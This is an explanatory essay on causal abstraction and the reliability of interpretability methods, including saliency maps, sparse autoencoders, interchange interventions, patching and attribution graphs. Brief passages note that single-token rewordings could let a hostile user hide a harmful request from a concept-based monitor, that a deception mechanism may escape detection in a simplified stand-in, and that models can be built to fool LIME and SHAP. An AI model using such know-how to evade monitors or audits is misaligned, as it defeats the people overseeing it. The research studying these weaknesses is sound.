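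Beckers and Halpern warn against this kind of grouping, where a researcher replaces several variables with their sum even though different values with the same sum lead to different outcomes. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, use the term "abstract invariance condition" for the requirement that two detailed values may share a name only if they have the same downstream effects. Their real-world example is cholesterol. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which of the two goes up.

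The term "total funds" satisfies the condition for one score and violates it for the other. Nobody can therefore tell from the vocabulary alone whether a term is safe to use, and past data may not reveal it either. If everyone on record had equal salary and savings, a and b would each be T/2, and the score a + 3b would always equal 2T. The term would predict every past score perfectly but fail once somebody raised their salary without changing their savings. Xia and Bareinboim note that researchers generally assume the condition holds when they use an abstraction. Verifying it is difficult because it requires the detailed causal model, which researchers rarely have.

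### Averaging over the lost detail

Most everyday words probably violate the condition, so banning every term that does would be severe. Xia and Bareinboim instead change what an intervention on such a term means. They call the result a projected abstraction and explain it with an example about insurance.

Two companies each sell three plans. Claims succeed 90 percent of the time under plans 1 and 3, but only 10 percent of the time under plan 2. Plan 3, which is expensive, makes up half of each company's sales. At the first company, plan 1 makes up 40 percent of sales and plan 2 makes up 10 percent. At the second company, these two shares are reversed. An analyst groups plans 1 and 2 as "cheap" and asks how often claims would succeed if customers took a cheap plan. At both companies the question has two answers, 90 percent if customers take plan 1 and 10 percent if they take plan 2.

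In a projected abstraction, "give the customer a cheap plan" means drawing one of the cheap plans at random, in the proportions in which that company sells them:

- First company: (0.4/0.5) · 0.9 + (0.1/0.5) · 0.1 = 0.74
- Second company: (0.1/0.5) · 0.9 + (0.4/0.5) · 0.1 = 0.26

The choice between plans 1 and 2 is now in the simple model's background variables, where it looks like chance. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a simple model built this way agrees with the detailed one on every question about the simple model's own terms, at all three of Pearl's levels, as long as everyone reads interventions as mixtures.

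But no customer's claim has a 74 percent chance of success, because each customer holds a plan with a chance of either 90 or 10 percent. The figure might help a regulator compare the companies, but it is of little use to a customer who can choose a plan, because it averages over the one choice that matters, which plan to hold.

The simple model also needs causal arrows that the detailed model lacks. In the detailed model, the company affects a claim only through the plan, so the company makes no difference once we know the plan. In the simple model, the company still matters among customers with cheap plans, because 0.74 and 0.26 differ. Xia and Bareinboim therefore add an arrow directly from company to claim. A reader who took this arrow literally might wrongly conclude that the second company handles claims more harshly. Similarly, if the plan also affected how long customers wait for a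 decision, the lost detail would make waiting times and approvals vary together, and the simple model would have to include a hidden common cause of both.

Leaving the arrows out is worse. Xia and Bareinboim trained two networks on pictures of coloured digits, using a simple model that recorded only whether each picture was light or dark. The network with the extra arrow got closer to the right answer with more data, but the one without the arrow never learned the right answer. A third network, trained on the full pictures, also improved but had larger errors than the one with the extra arrow because it had far more detail to model.

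Mixtures also depend on current habits. If the first company started to sell both cheap plans equally often, its figure would drop from 0.74 to 0.5, even though no plan had changed. Xia and Bareinboim also acknowledge that their basic definition permits other ways of weighting the detailed interventions. For the score a + 3b, the weights determine whether "set T to 4" gives a score nearer to 4 or 12. An explanation based on a mixture keeps causal content, but only about an average over a particular population, and anyone who wants to act on it has to know which population.

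### Agreement without information

Few simple models will match a detailed one exactly, so it helps to measure the mismatch. The most direct measure is a consistency error, which Rischel proposed in 2020. For each intervention, we can compute the effect in the detailed model and then translate the result into the simple model's terms, or translate the intervention first and compute its effect in the simple model. We measure the distance between the two resulting probability distributions, and the overall error is the largest of these distances.

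Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, show why a small consistency error isn't enough. Laboratory A has a causal model of smoking and lung cancer. Laboratory B has a model in which smoking affects a general health index. If we match smoking with smoking and lung cancer with the health index, the consistency error is about 0.385. If Laboratory A instead translates its model into one with a single state, the error is exactly 0, because translating before or after any intervention gives that same state. But the single-state model contains no information about how smoking affects health, just as a refusal letter that reads "we considered the information in your application" contains none about what caused the refusal.

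Zennaro and colleagues define four measures of error for different uses of an abstraction. The measures differ in whether the user states the change in detailed or simple terms and whether they need the result in detailed or simple terms.

| Error | Change stated in | Result needed in | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Detailed terms | Simple terms | Two laboratories send patients for further tests on the basis of a health index, and want both models to select the same proportion |
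| Interventional information loss | Detailed terms | Detailed terms | A laboratory replaces an expensive part of its own model with a cheap simple one, then uses the result to predict car accidents |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | Simple terms | Simple terms | A laboratory with a simple model of the environment and lung cancer wants its predictions to match those of a finer model |
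| Interventional superresolution consistency | Simple terms | Detailed terms | A laboratory recommends treatments from a simple model, and the details it fills in have to match a finer one |

Three of the errors require someone to go back from a simple term to the detailed states it covers. Zennaro and colleagues spread the probability evenly over all of those states, and they admit that this may be physically meaningless. (Xia and Bareinboim's mixture, by contrast, weights the states by how often they occur.)

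Information loss is the most demanding standard, because it is never smaller than any of the other three errors. The single-state model will usually fail it, because translating into its one state and back gives the same even spread of guesses about the patient for smoking and not smoking.

In a simulation by Zennaro and colleagues, the choice of measure affected which predictions were accurate. They looked for the best simple substitute for a detailed model of smoking and health, once by consistency and once by information loss. With smoking set to 0, the detailed model gave a probability of 0.607 for a positive health index, and the substitute chosen for consistency gave 0.600. But when this substitute replaced part of the detailed model, the predicted probability of a car accident was 0.256 instead of 0.679. The substitute chosen to minimize information loss did better on accidents, at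 0.427, but worse on the health index, where it gave 0.498 and the detailed model gave 0.413.

The choice of interventions to include in the error also matters. In a second simulation, about the environment and lung cancer, Zennaro and colleagues looked for the best map between a fixed detailed model and a fixed simple one. They chose one map by its errors on every causal intervention and another by its errors on only the relevant ones. The first map was a compromise between many interventions, and it did worse on the one the laboratory cared about. The models are small and simulated, so the sizes of the errors mean little, but the simulations suggest that a claim of approximate faithfulness should state which interventions it covers and how much detail the answers need.

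### When the map does the work

So far we have taken the map τ as given, but researchers studying a real network have to find it. They have a great deal of freedom in choosing τ, so the same machine can fit more than one description.

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit with the same four inputs. One of its internal variables, D1, records whether the first two inputs are equal. The other, D2, holds the final answer, which the output copies. Neither variable records whether the last two inputs are equal. But if we define B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 agree and 0 when they don't, it always has the value that B2 had in the original circuit. The match also holds under interventions, provided that "set B2 to 0" means changing D2 so that it disagrees with D1. So whether the second circuit compares its last two inputs depends on whether we accept this change as an intervention on a single thing.

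In large networks, a concept seldom corresponds to one neuron, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable of a proposed algorithm. Then they replace the assigned coordinates with their values from another input (an interchange intervention), convert the result back into activations, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The score is the proportion of correct predictions.

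Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map may be arbitrarily complex, any network passes this test perfectly for any algorithm that gives the right answers. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
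- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they name cases in which the second or third can fail. The assumptions also roughly explain why the result is true. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation and calculate any intermediate value that any algorithm would have computed from it. Because each output can be produced by some activation, the map can also convert the altered coordinates back into an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the algorithm, while the network only stores the input and produces the output. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting.

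The proof shows only that such maps exist, so they also ran experiments to test whether one could be found in practice. They trained a three-layer network on a version of the equality task above, in which each of the four inputs is a short list of numbers. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, the scores for two candidate algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network had finished its comparisons by then. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers, so this apparent evidence disappeared. Non-linear maps also scored over 80 percent on an untrained network with random weights.

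The result was even starker for Pythia, a family of small language models. The task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines which of the two names appears twice and then outputs the other one. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million weights, never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. For models with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. This goes beyond the theorem, since these models don't solve the task.

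One candidate algorithm, which copied the first input to an internal variable, scored around 50 percent under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear maps were too small for it. Even so, a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence about a network, because a network with random weights can get the same score.

Méloux and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). As Sun and Toneva summarise it in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), one circuit (the part of a network that produces a given behaviour) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This holds whether researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, or isolate a circuit first and then interpret it. Several different explanations may therefore pass the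 same tests.

How much it matters whether the network itself performs the steps in an explanation depends on how people use the explanation. Two algorithms with the same outputs make the same predictions about edited application forms, so a refused applicant can use either. An engineer who wants to remove one step from the network, such as a check on employment, needs to know that the network performs that step and that the map isn't calculating it from a stored copy of the form.

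### What each restriction takes for granted

Researchers could limit the map by requiring each variable of the algorithm to correspond to its own set of neurons, with no change of coordinates, but this assumes that networks store information neuron by neuron. Some evidence supports that assumption, including a neuron with a recognisable meaning in an early language model, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

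Most researchers allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks encode concepts along straight directions in the space of activations. The theorem does not apply under this restriction. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score followed the model's own performance fairly closely during training, while the most complex map scored nearly 100 percent from the start. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear assumption, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss any causes encoded that way.

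A compromise would be to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. This requires deciding how much added accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that. Researchers faced the same problem in an older debate about probes, small models trained to read a concept from activations, and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues recommend that researchers decide case by case, using linear maps if there is reason to think the relevant concepts are linear and otherwise accepting some trade-off.

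Sun and Toneva instead accept that explanations aren't unique, and ask whether two networks share an explanation without specifying what it is. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that have no effect on the behaviour in question. They then test whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own original more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if the comparison doesn't distinguish the networks, and 0 if each variant always resembles its own original more.

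They first tried this where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six solutions by hand, four of which sort the list while the other two count duplicates, and produced 100 networks for each solution. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences with two names. The average score was at least 0.73 within each family and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. (Two of the Pythia models did resemble particular GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.)

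If the method holds up, researchers could explain a small network and apply the explanation to a much larger one. They would still have to explain the small network, and the method can't verify that explanation. It also doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a map. Sun and Toneva point out that if every alignment is permissible, any circuit implements the most trivial explanation, which treats the whole model as a single step. Their measure of resemblance is also linear, though they mention that others are possible.

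The remaining reply is to require that the map work on cases that weren't used to find it. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalization and prediction. An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this. Their non-linear maps did well on new sentences about familiar names, but scored low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names, which a real account of how the model picks a name shouldn't depend on.

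This requirement has the advantage of assuming nothing about how networks store information, but it depends on somebody choosing the right new cases. Tests on new sentences alone would have missed the faulty maps, whose errors appeared only with new names. The lender's records never separate steady jobs from high incomes, so a researcher could test the map on a held-out half of them and still not learn which of the two the network uses.

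## Tests of how explanations break when conditions change

In the lender's old records, applicants with a high income always had a steady job and vice versa, so only a change in who applies can show which of the two its model uses. Suppose the lender expands into a region where half the applicants have a steady job, half have a high income, and the two are unrelated. The model still approves exactly the applicants with high incomes. The explanation "approved because of a steady job" predicted every decision in the old population, but it predicts only half of the decisions about the new applicants.

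| Steady job | High income | Share of new applicants | Model's decision | Prediction from the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | Refuse | Approve |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | Approve | Refuse |
| No | No | 1/4 | Refuse | Refuse |

Explaining the new applicants' decisions by their jobs would be no more accurate than random guessing. The job predicts the decision only for applicants whose job and income match, so the explanation's accuracy depends on how common such applicants are. "Approved because of a high income" is right in any population, because the model's output depends only on income. An explanation that requires both a steady job and a high income would be right for three quarters of the new applicants, since it includes the real cause but adds a condition that the model doesn't have.

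An explanation is brittle if it works on the original cases but fails after a small change to the input, data or model. The job explanation was already brittle when it was first given.

Researchers sometimes study a simplified copy of a network, made for example by keeping only the strongest few directions in some of its internal representations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that such copies behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of data but followed them less closely on new kinds, such as code in unseen programming languages. The copies often did worse than the originals on the new kinds, so anyone relying on a copy would have underestimated the original.

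*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same concern about safety checks. Two networks can produce the same outputs by different algorithms, so if researchers find no mechanism for deception in a readable stand-in for a network, the network itself may still have one.

Researchers have also tested explanations by changing the input slightly, scrambling the model's weights, building a model to mislead the explainer, and switching to another explanation method. When an explanation changes in such a test, either the explanation or the model may be at fault, because a faithful explanation of an unstable model should change too.

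### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly. They computed three kinds of saliency map for each photograph, which are feature attributions shown as pictures that mark the most important pixels. Then they randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 8. The label stayed the same and the classifier remained about as confident, but on average fewer than 30 percent of the original 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000.

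That figure overstates how much the random noise damaged the maps, because their overall shape stayed mostly intact. Changes designed to disturb the maps did more damage. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one such change moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck, though the network still labelled the picture correctly.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are broken. The simplest maps show the gradient, which measures how fast the network's score changes when each pixel changes very slightly. A network's gradient can differ sharply between two nearly identical pictures because the score isn't a weighted sum of the pixels. If it were, the gradient would be the list of weights, which is the same for every picture.

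A toy lender illustrates this. Its score is the larger of two numbers, an applicant's income a and savings b:

score = max(a, b)

If income is 5.1 and savings are 5.0, the score is 5.1, and the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings. If income drops to 4.9, the score falls by only 0.1, to 5.0, but the explanation reverses: the gradient is now 0 for income and 1 for savings. Both explanations are correct about very small changes, so the instability is in the model.

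An applicant with an income of 5.1 who is told that only income counts can still be misled. They may expect their score to fall to zero if their income does, but it would fall by just 0.1. The gradient is brittle here because it describes only the effect of very small changes. The explanation "The lender goes by whichever is larger" is true of both applicants and also predicts the effects of large changes.

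Explanation methods can add their own instability. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added noise to pictures of handwritten digits and found that the explanations varied considerably even though the predicted probabilities barely changed. LIME was especially sensitive. It builds its explanations from a few patches of the image, so a small change can replace a whole patch.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested the concepts that sparse autoencoders extract from a language model's activations. They changed a single token (a word or part of a word) in short texts and compared the active concepts before and after. They used open models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 9 billion weights.

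When Li and colleagues chose the token to disturb the concepts, only about 20 to 30 percent of the original concepts remained among the most active. Even replacing a word with an ordinary synonym reduced the overlap to 66–73 percent. Individual concepts were more stable under synonyms, and none of those the researchers had singled out switched on or off.

To find out whether the model itself had changed, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect a broad property from its activations, such as whether a request was harmful. After the deliberate changes, the classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The model therefore seems to have kept the broad meaning of the text even though the list of concepts changed, which suggests that the explanation was less stable than the model's representation. The activations must have changed somewhat, since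 an autoencoder always gives the same concepts for the same activation, and the classifiers would probably not detect finer changes in meaning.

This is a concern for anyone who uses such a list to monitor a model, because a harmless rewording could make the model appear to be processing something else, and a hostile user could hide a harmful request from the monitor.

### Scrambling what the model has learned

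An explanation can also fail by staying the same when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should change.

Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which takes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero while calculating the gradient, produced almost the same maps throughout, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the label "bird", so people who judge maps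 by eye would probably accept it.

With Integrated Gradients, a popular method, the shape of the bird was still visible after several layers had lost their trained weights. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, stopped matching the originals almost immediately.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had learned nothing about how a digit's shape relates to its name. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for its label. A map that stays the same when a model is trained on medical scans with shuffled diagnoses can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

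The explanations that stayed the same in these tests were at fault, because the model had changed completely. But passing the test proves little, since even a meaningless pattern computed from the network's weights would change when the weights did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a more recent kind of image network and finds that the maps change strongly. This result supports the claim that the maps depend on the network's weights, but not the paper's stronger interpretation that they show what the network uses.

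Sparse autoencoders have had trouble with comparable tests. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues from the same year. In that work, autoencoders with different random starting points produced different sets of features. Random baselines also matched fully trained autoencoders on two kinds of test, one of which edited the model's internal states. Either the trained features capture less than their labels suggest, or these tests are too weak to show what training adds.

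A milder test swaps one working model for another. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) computes explanations on two small open models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, and compares them with explanations for the much larger GPT-4o. The small models' explanations reached over 90 percent fidelity, so using them in place of GPT-4o's could save researchers a lot of money. The models may well rely on the same words, but the explanations could also depend mainly on the text and very little on the model. Running the same comparison on a model with scrambled weights would help to tell which.

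### Misleading models and unfamiliar inputs

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could exploit the altered inputs on which LIME and SHAP rely. Using data on criminal defendants, local communities and German loan applicants, they built models that discriminated by race or sex in real cases but not on the altered inputs, which look different from real records. The explanations then mostly pointed to harmless features. (*SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to counter such manipulation.)

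These explanations were roughly accurate for the altered inputs, on which the models behaved harmlessly, but wrong about how the models decided real people's cases.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make explanations misleading for models that aren't designed to deceive. To test whether a word mattered, a researcher may replace it with zeros or a random word. Madsen and colleagues argue that if the model wasn't trained on inputs with such replacements, the change in output shows how the model extrapolates rather than what the word contributed.

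But a test may need unfamiliar inputs, such as the edited form with a steady job and a low income. Someone who wants to predict how the lender will treat applicants in the new region should test such forms, because real people there will submit them. The results could mislead someone who only wants to explain past decisions if the model treats odd combinations in a way that never affected a past applicant.

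Madsen and colleagues propose to train models on the altered inputs that researchers will later use for testing. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a language model with 8 billion weights from the developer Guide Labs. During training, a random share of the words in each text disappears behind a special mask, and the model learns to restore them. A masked word is then a familiar input, and a researcher can score word i by

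α_i = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x∖i)

where ℓ(x) is the model's score for a given output on the full text x, and ℓ(x∖i) is the score with word i masked.

Madsen and colleagues call such scores faithful if they predict the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and if those changes are of a kind the model was trained on. Masking satisfies the second condition but doesn't guarantee that the predictions are correct.

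Suppose the lender trained a model on its old records, masking some fields during training. Everyone with a steady job in those records had a high income, so the model would learn to approve applicants with steady jobs when income was masked, and to use income when the job was masked. Masking either field alone for an approved applicant would leave the output at 1, so both fields would score 0. But masking both would lower the output to the average, 1/2, although the two scores of 0 imply no change. The test would give income no credit even if the model used only income on complete forms.

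This model has learned to handle masks by filling gaps from correlations in the data. Removing a field therefore raises the same problem as Shapley values that condition on the data. The training also changes the model, which now uses the job whenever the income is missing.

The proposal still seems useful for developers who want to avoid arbitrary replacement values. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the method may reduce ability only modestly. However, developers would need to train or retrain models to use it, and it offers little to an auditor who distrusts the developer, because the developer controls the training.

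### Disagreement between methods

A bank can get a different explanation for the same decision by switching explanation software, even if the model and the application stay the same. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

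Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. Their feature agreement measure is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that also have the same rank in both. If one method ranks income, debts and age in that order, and another ranks debts, income and age, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 1/3.

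For news articles, Krishna and colleagues looked at the top 11 words, and rank agreement between explanation methods was below 0.1 in most comparisons. The methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, who were each described by 20 features, than about criminal defendants, who were described by seven. The researchers suggest that longer lists of features leave more room for different rankings.

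For photographs, agreement between explanation methods seemed to depend on the size of the features they scored. LIME and a version of SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored whole regions of the picture. Two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

The methods may disagree because they measure different things. An unstable model can't be the cause, because nobody changed the model. The toy lender's score is the larger of income and savings. For an applicant with income of 5.1 and savings of 5.0, the gradient is 1 for income and 0 for savings, while the Shapley values, measured from zero income and zero savings, are 2.6 and 2.5. Both results are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and the Shapley values divide up the whole score.

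Practitioners seldom resolve disagreements between explanation methods by asking which question they need answered. In a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86 percent of responses either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that the respondent didn't know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers one of the goals of training, so that developers can control how much the explainers disagree. This may produce models that are easier to explain. But agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right when developers have trained the model to produce it.

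### Consistency and faithfulness

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, turn tests of this kind into criteria for robust explanations. They start with a single method. If X is the method, z_i and z_j are two cases, d′ measures the distance between cases and d the distance between explanations, they require:

- d′(z_i, z_j) < ε ⇒ d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) < δ, so similar cases get similar explanations.
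- d′(z_i, z_j) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) > δ′, so different cases get different explanations.

The thresholds ε, ε′, δ and δ′ depend on the context. A case consists of an input and its output, so a tiny change to the input that flips the decision can count as a big difference between cases. Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version of the rule for different cases, because the same explanation may sometimes be appropriate for two different cases.

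They apply both rules to models as well as to cases. They interpret Adebayo and colleagues' experiment as showing that most saliency maps fail to distinguish different models. That seems too strong, since gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the experiment's tests.

Once each method has met these requirements, Schuster and Boge compare several methods that have the same goal. The methods should agree about the same case or model, and they shouldn't give matching explanations for very different ones. Agreement is informative if the methods are prone to different errors, because they are then unlikely to share an error. The manipulated models offer some support for this. Slack and colleagues found that models designed to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP, so an auditor who used both could have noticed a discrepancy.

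An explanation can meet all these criteria and still be false. In the lender's old population, all approved applicants get the steady-job explanation and refused ones get a different one. Any two methods that rely on the correlations in the records could both produce it. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs is usually enough to measure how much two models differ. By that measure, a lender that decides by job and one that decides by income count as the same model on the old records, and the same explanation can meet the criteria for both.

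A faithful explanation can also fail the criteria. The toy lender gives nearly identical scores to two applicants who both have savings of 5.0 and have incomes of 5.1 and 4.9, but their gradients are opposite. A method that correctly reports these gradients fails the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations.

Robustness is therefore evidence of consistency. It supports faithfulness only to the extent that the methods would have made different mistakes and the test cases distinguish between the possible causes. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness, but they consider it the only generally available means of making explanations more trustworthy, because the right explanation is usually unknown. They leave open how often robust explanations are correct. Researchers would have to measure this on models whose workings they already know.

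## Experiments that change a model's internal states

Researchers with access to a network can overwrite any of its activations and see how the output changes, so they don't have to infer the network's steps from inputs and outputs alone. A common method, the interchange intervention, replaces an internal state with the one the model had on another input. If the researchers' hypothesis is right, the output should change as it predicts.

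### Swapping a partial sum

The Stanford AI Lab's post demonstrates the procedure by using it to find out how a small network adds three numbers. The network has three hidden states, L1, L2 and L3, and its totals are always right.

1. State a hypothesis as a small causal model. Perhaps the network first computes S = x1 + x2, keeps the third number separate, and then outputs S + x3. The hypothesis must also name a location, for example that L3 holds S.
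2. Choose a base input and a source input. For the base [1, 3, 5], S is 4 and the total is 9. For the source [4, 5, 6], S is 9 and the total is 15.
3. Predict the result of the swap from the causal model. With S from the source and the third number from the base, the total is 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the swap in the network. Run it on the source and record L3, then run it on the base, overwriting L3 with the recorded value.
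5. Compare the output with the prediction, and repeat with many other pairs. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The number 14 is the wrong total for both inputs, so the network is unlikely to output it unless L3 carries the partial sum. A second network could add the last two numbers first, with x1 in L3 and x2 + x3 in L1. Its totals would also always be right, but the same swap would make it output 4 + 8 = 12. The table shows three swaps into the base [1, 3, 5].

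| Source | Predicted output | Network that adds the first two numbers first | Network that adds the last two numbers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5, 6] | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| [1, 6, 2] | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| [4, 3, 6] | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Accuracy | | 3/3 | 1/3 |

The second network passes the last test only because the source and the base have the same second number. If this were true of every test pair, the wrong hypothesis would score 100 percent.

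A source such as [2, 2, 7], whose partial sum is also 4, can show that L3 holds something other than the sum. If L3 holds the sum, the output stays at 9 after the swap, whereas the second network would output 2 + 8 = 10. An output of 9 can't show that L3 matters, though, because swapping a state that the network never uses would also give 9. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests hypotheses with swaps of this kind. It replaces states with others that are equivalent under the hypothesis and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

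Finding the right location to change is difficult. The partial sum could be stored in any of seven combinations of three hidden states, but a layer of 768 neurons has more than 10^231 combinations. Researchers narrow the search with probes and feature attributions, or train a map to find the location. However, a flexible enough map can find almost any algorithm in almost any network.

### Restoring part of a run

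Often researchers have no complete causal model to test and only suspect that some component matters. They can then use activation patching, which starts from a clean prompt and a corrupted one, for example with different names. They run the model on the corrupted prompt but copy some activations from the clean run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measures how much of the original behaviour comes back:

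recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

Here g measures the behaviour, for example by how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. If g is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the recovery is 6/8 = 0.75.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) applied patching to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. As in the Pythia experiments, the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information between word positions. Restoring the output of a single head, in the tenth of the model's twelve layers, gave a recovery of 1.02. The heads with the largest effects matched those that earlier researchers had found.

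### From Austin to Sacramento

Patching can locate a component that matters without showing what information it carries. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI developer Anthropic tried to identify both the components that matter and the information they carry. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have learned a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it may first identify the state as Texas.

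To look for intermediate steps, they built a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the original. It replaces parts of the network with units that resemble those of a sparse autoencoder and that researchers can label. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the active units contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. One path in the graph went from Dallas through units labelled "Texas" to Austin, and another went more directly from Dallas to Austin.

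Lindsey and colleagues tested the first path in the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" units and activated "California" units taken from a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital.

This result is less conclusive than the 14 in the adding network, because Sacramento is also the right answer to the prompt about Oakland. The swapped units might have carried "Sacramento" instead of "California". The units' labels are evidence against this, but they are based on which other texts activate the units. A base prompt that asked for something else, such as the state's largest city, would distinguish the two possibilities.

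The replacement model also limits what the graph can show about the original model. For a given prompt, it copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. It also needs correction terms for whatever its units fail to reproduce, and the graph doesn't identify any causes within those terms. An arrow in the graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model until someone tests it there.

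The swap is such a test, and it gives good evidence that the "Texas" units affect the answer. It doesn't show that the graph contains everything the answer depends on. Lindsey and colleagues also chose how strongly to activate the new units, and some of their swaps to other places needed stronger activation. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

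### Hypotheses that hold for some inputs

Many hypotheses get a middling score on interchange interventions. Such a score is hard to interpret because the hypothesis could be slightly wrong for all inputs, or exactly right for some and useless for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases by linking two inputs if swapping internal states between them has the effect the hypothesis predicts in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are linked. In the second adding network, all inputs in such a group would have the same second number.

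Li and colleagues first trained GPT-2 small on a logic task whose answer is "(A and B) or C". One location inside the model seemed to hold the final answer, and this hypothesis was about 78 percent accurate. For the inputs where it worked, "A and B" was false, so the answer was the same as C. The location evidently carried C rather than the full answer. They then repeated the procedure on "A and B" and recovered the whole formula.

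Another test used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. A prompt lists ten people filling containers, such as John filling a cup with beer, and then asks who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. It held mainly for the first three positions and the last one. A classifier that used the model's internal units could pick out new inputs for which the hypothesis held, and on those inputs the interchange intervention accuracy was 98 percent.

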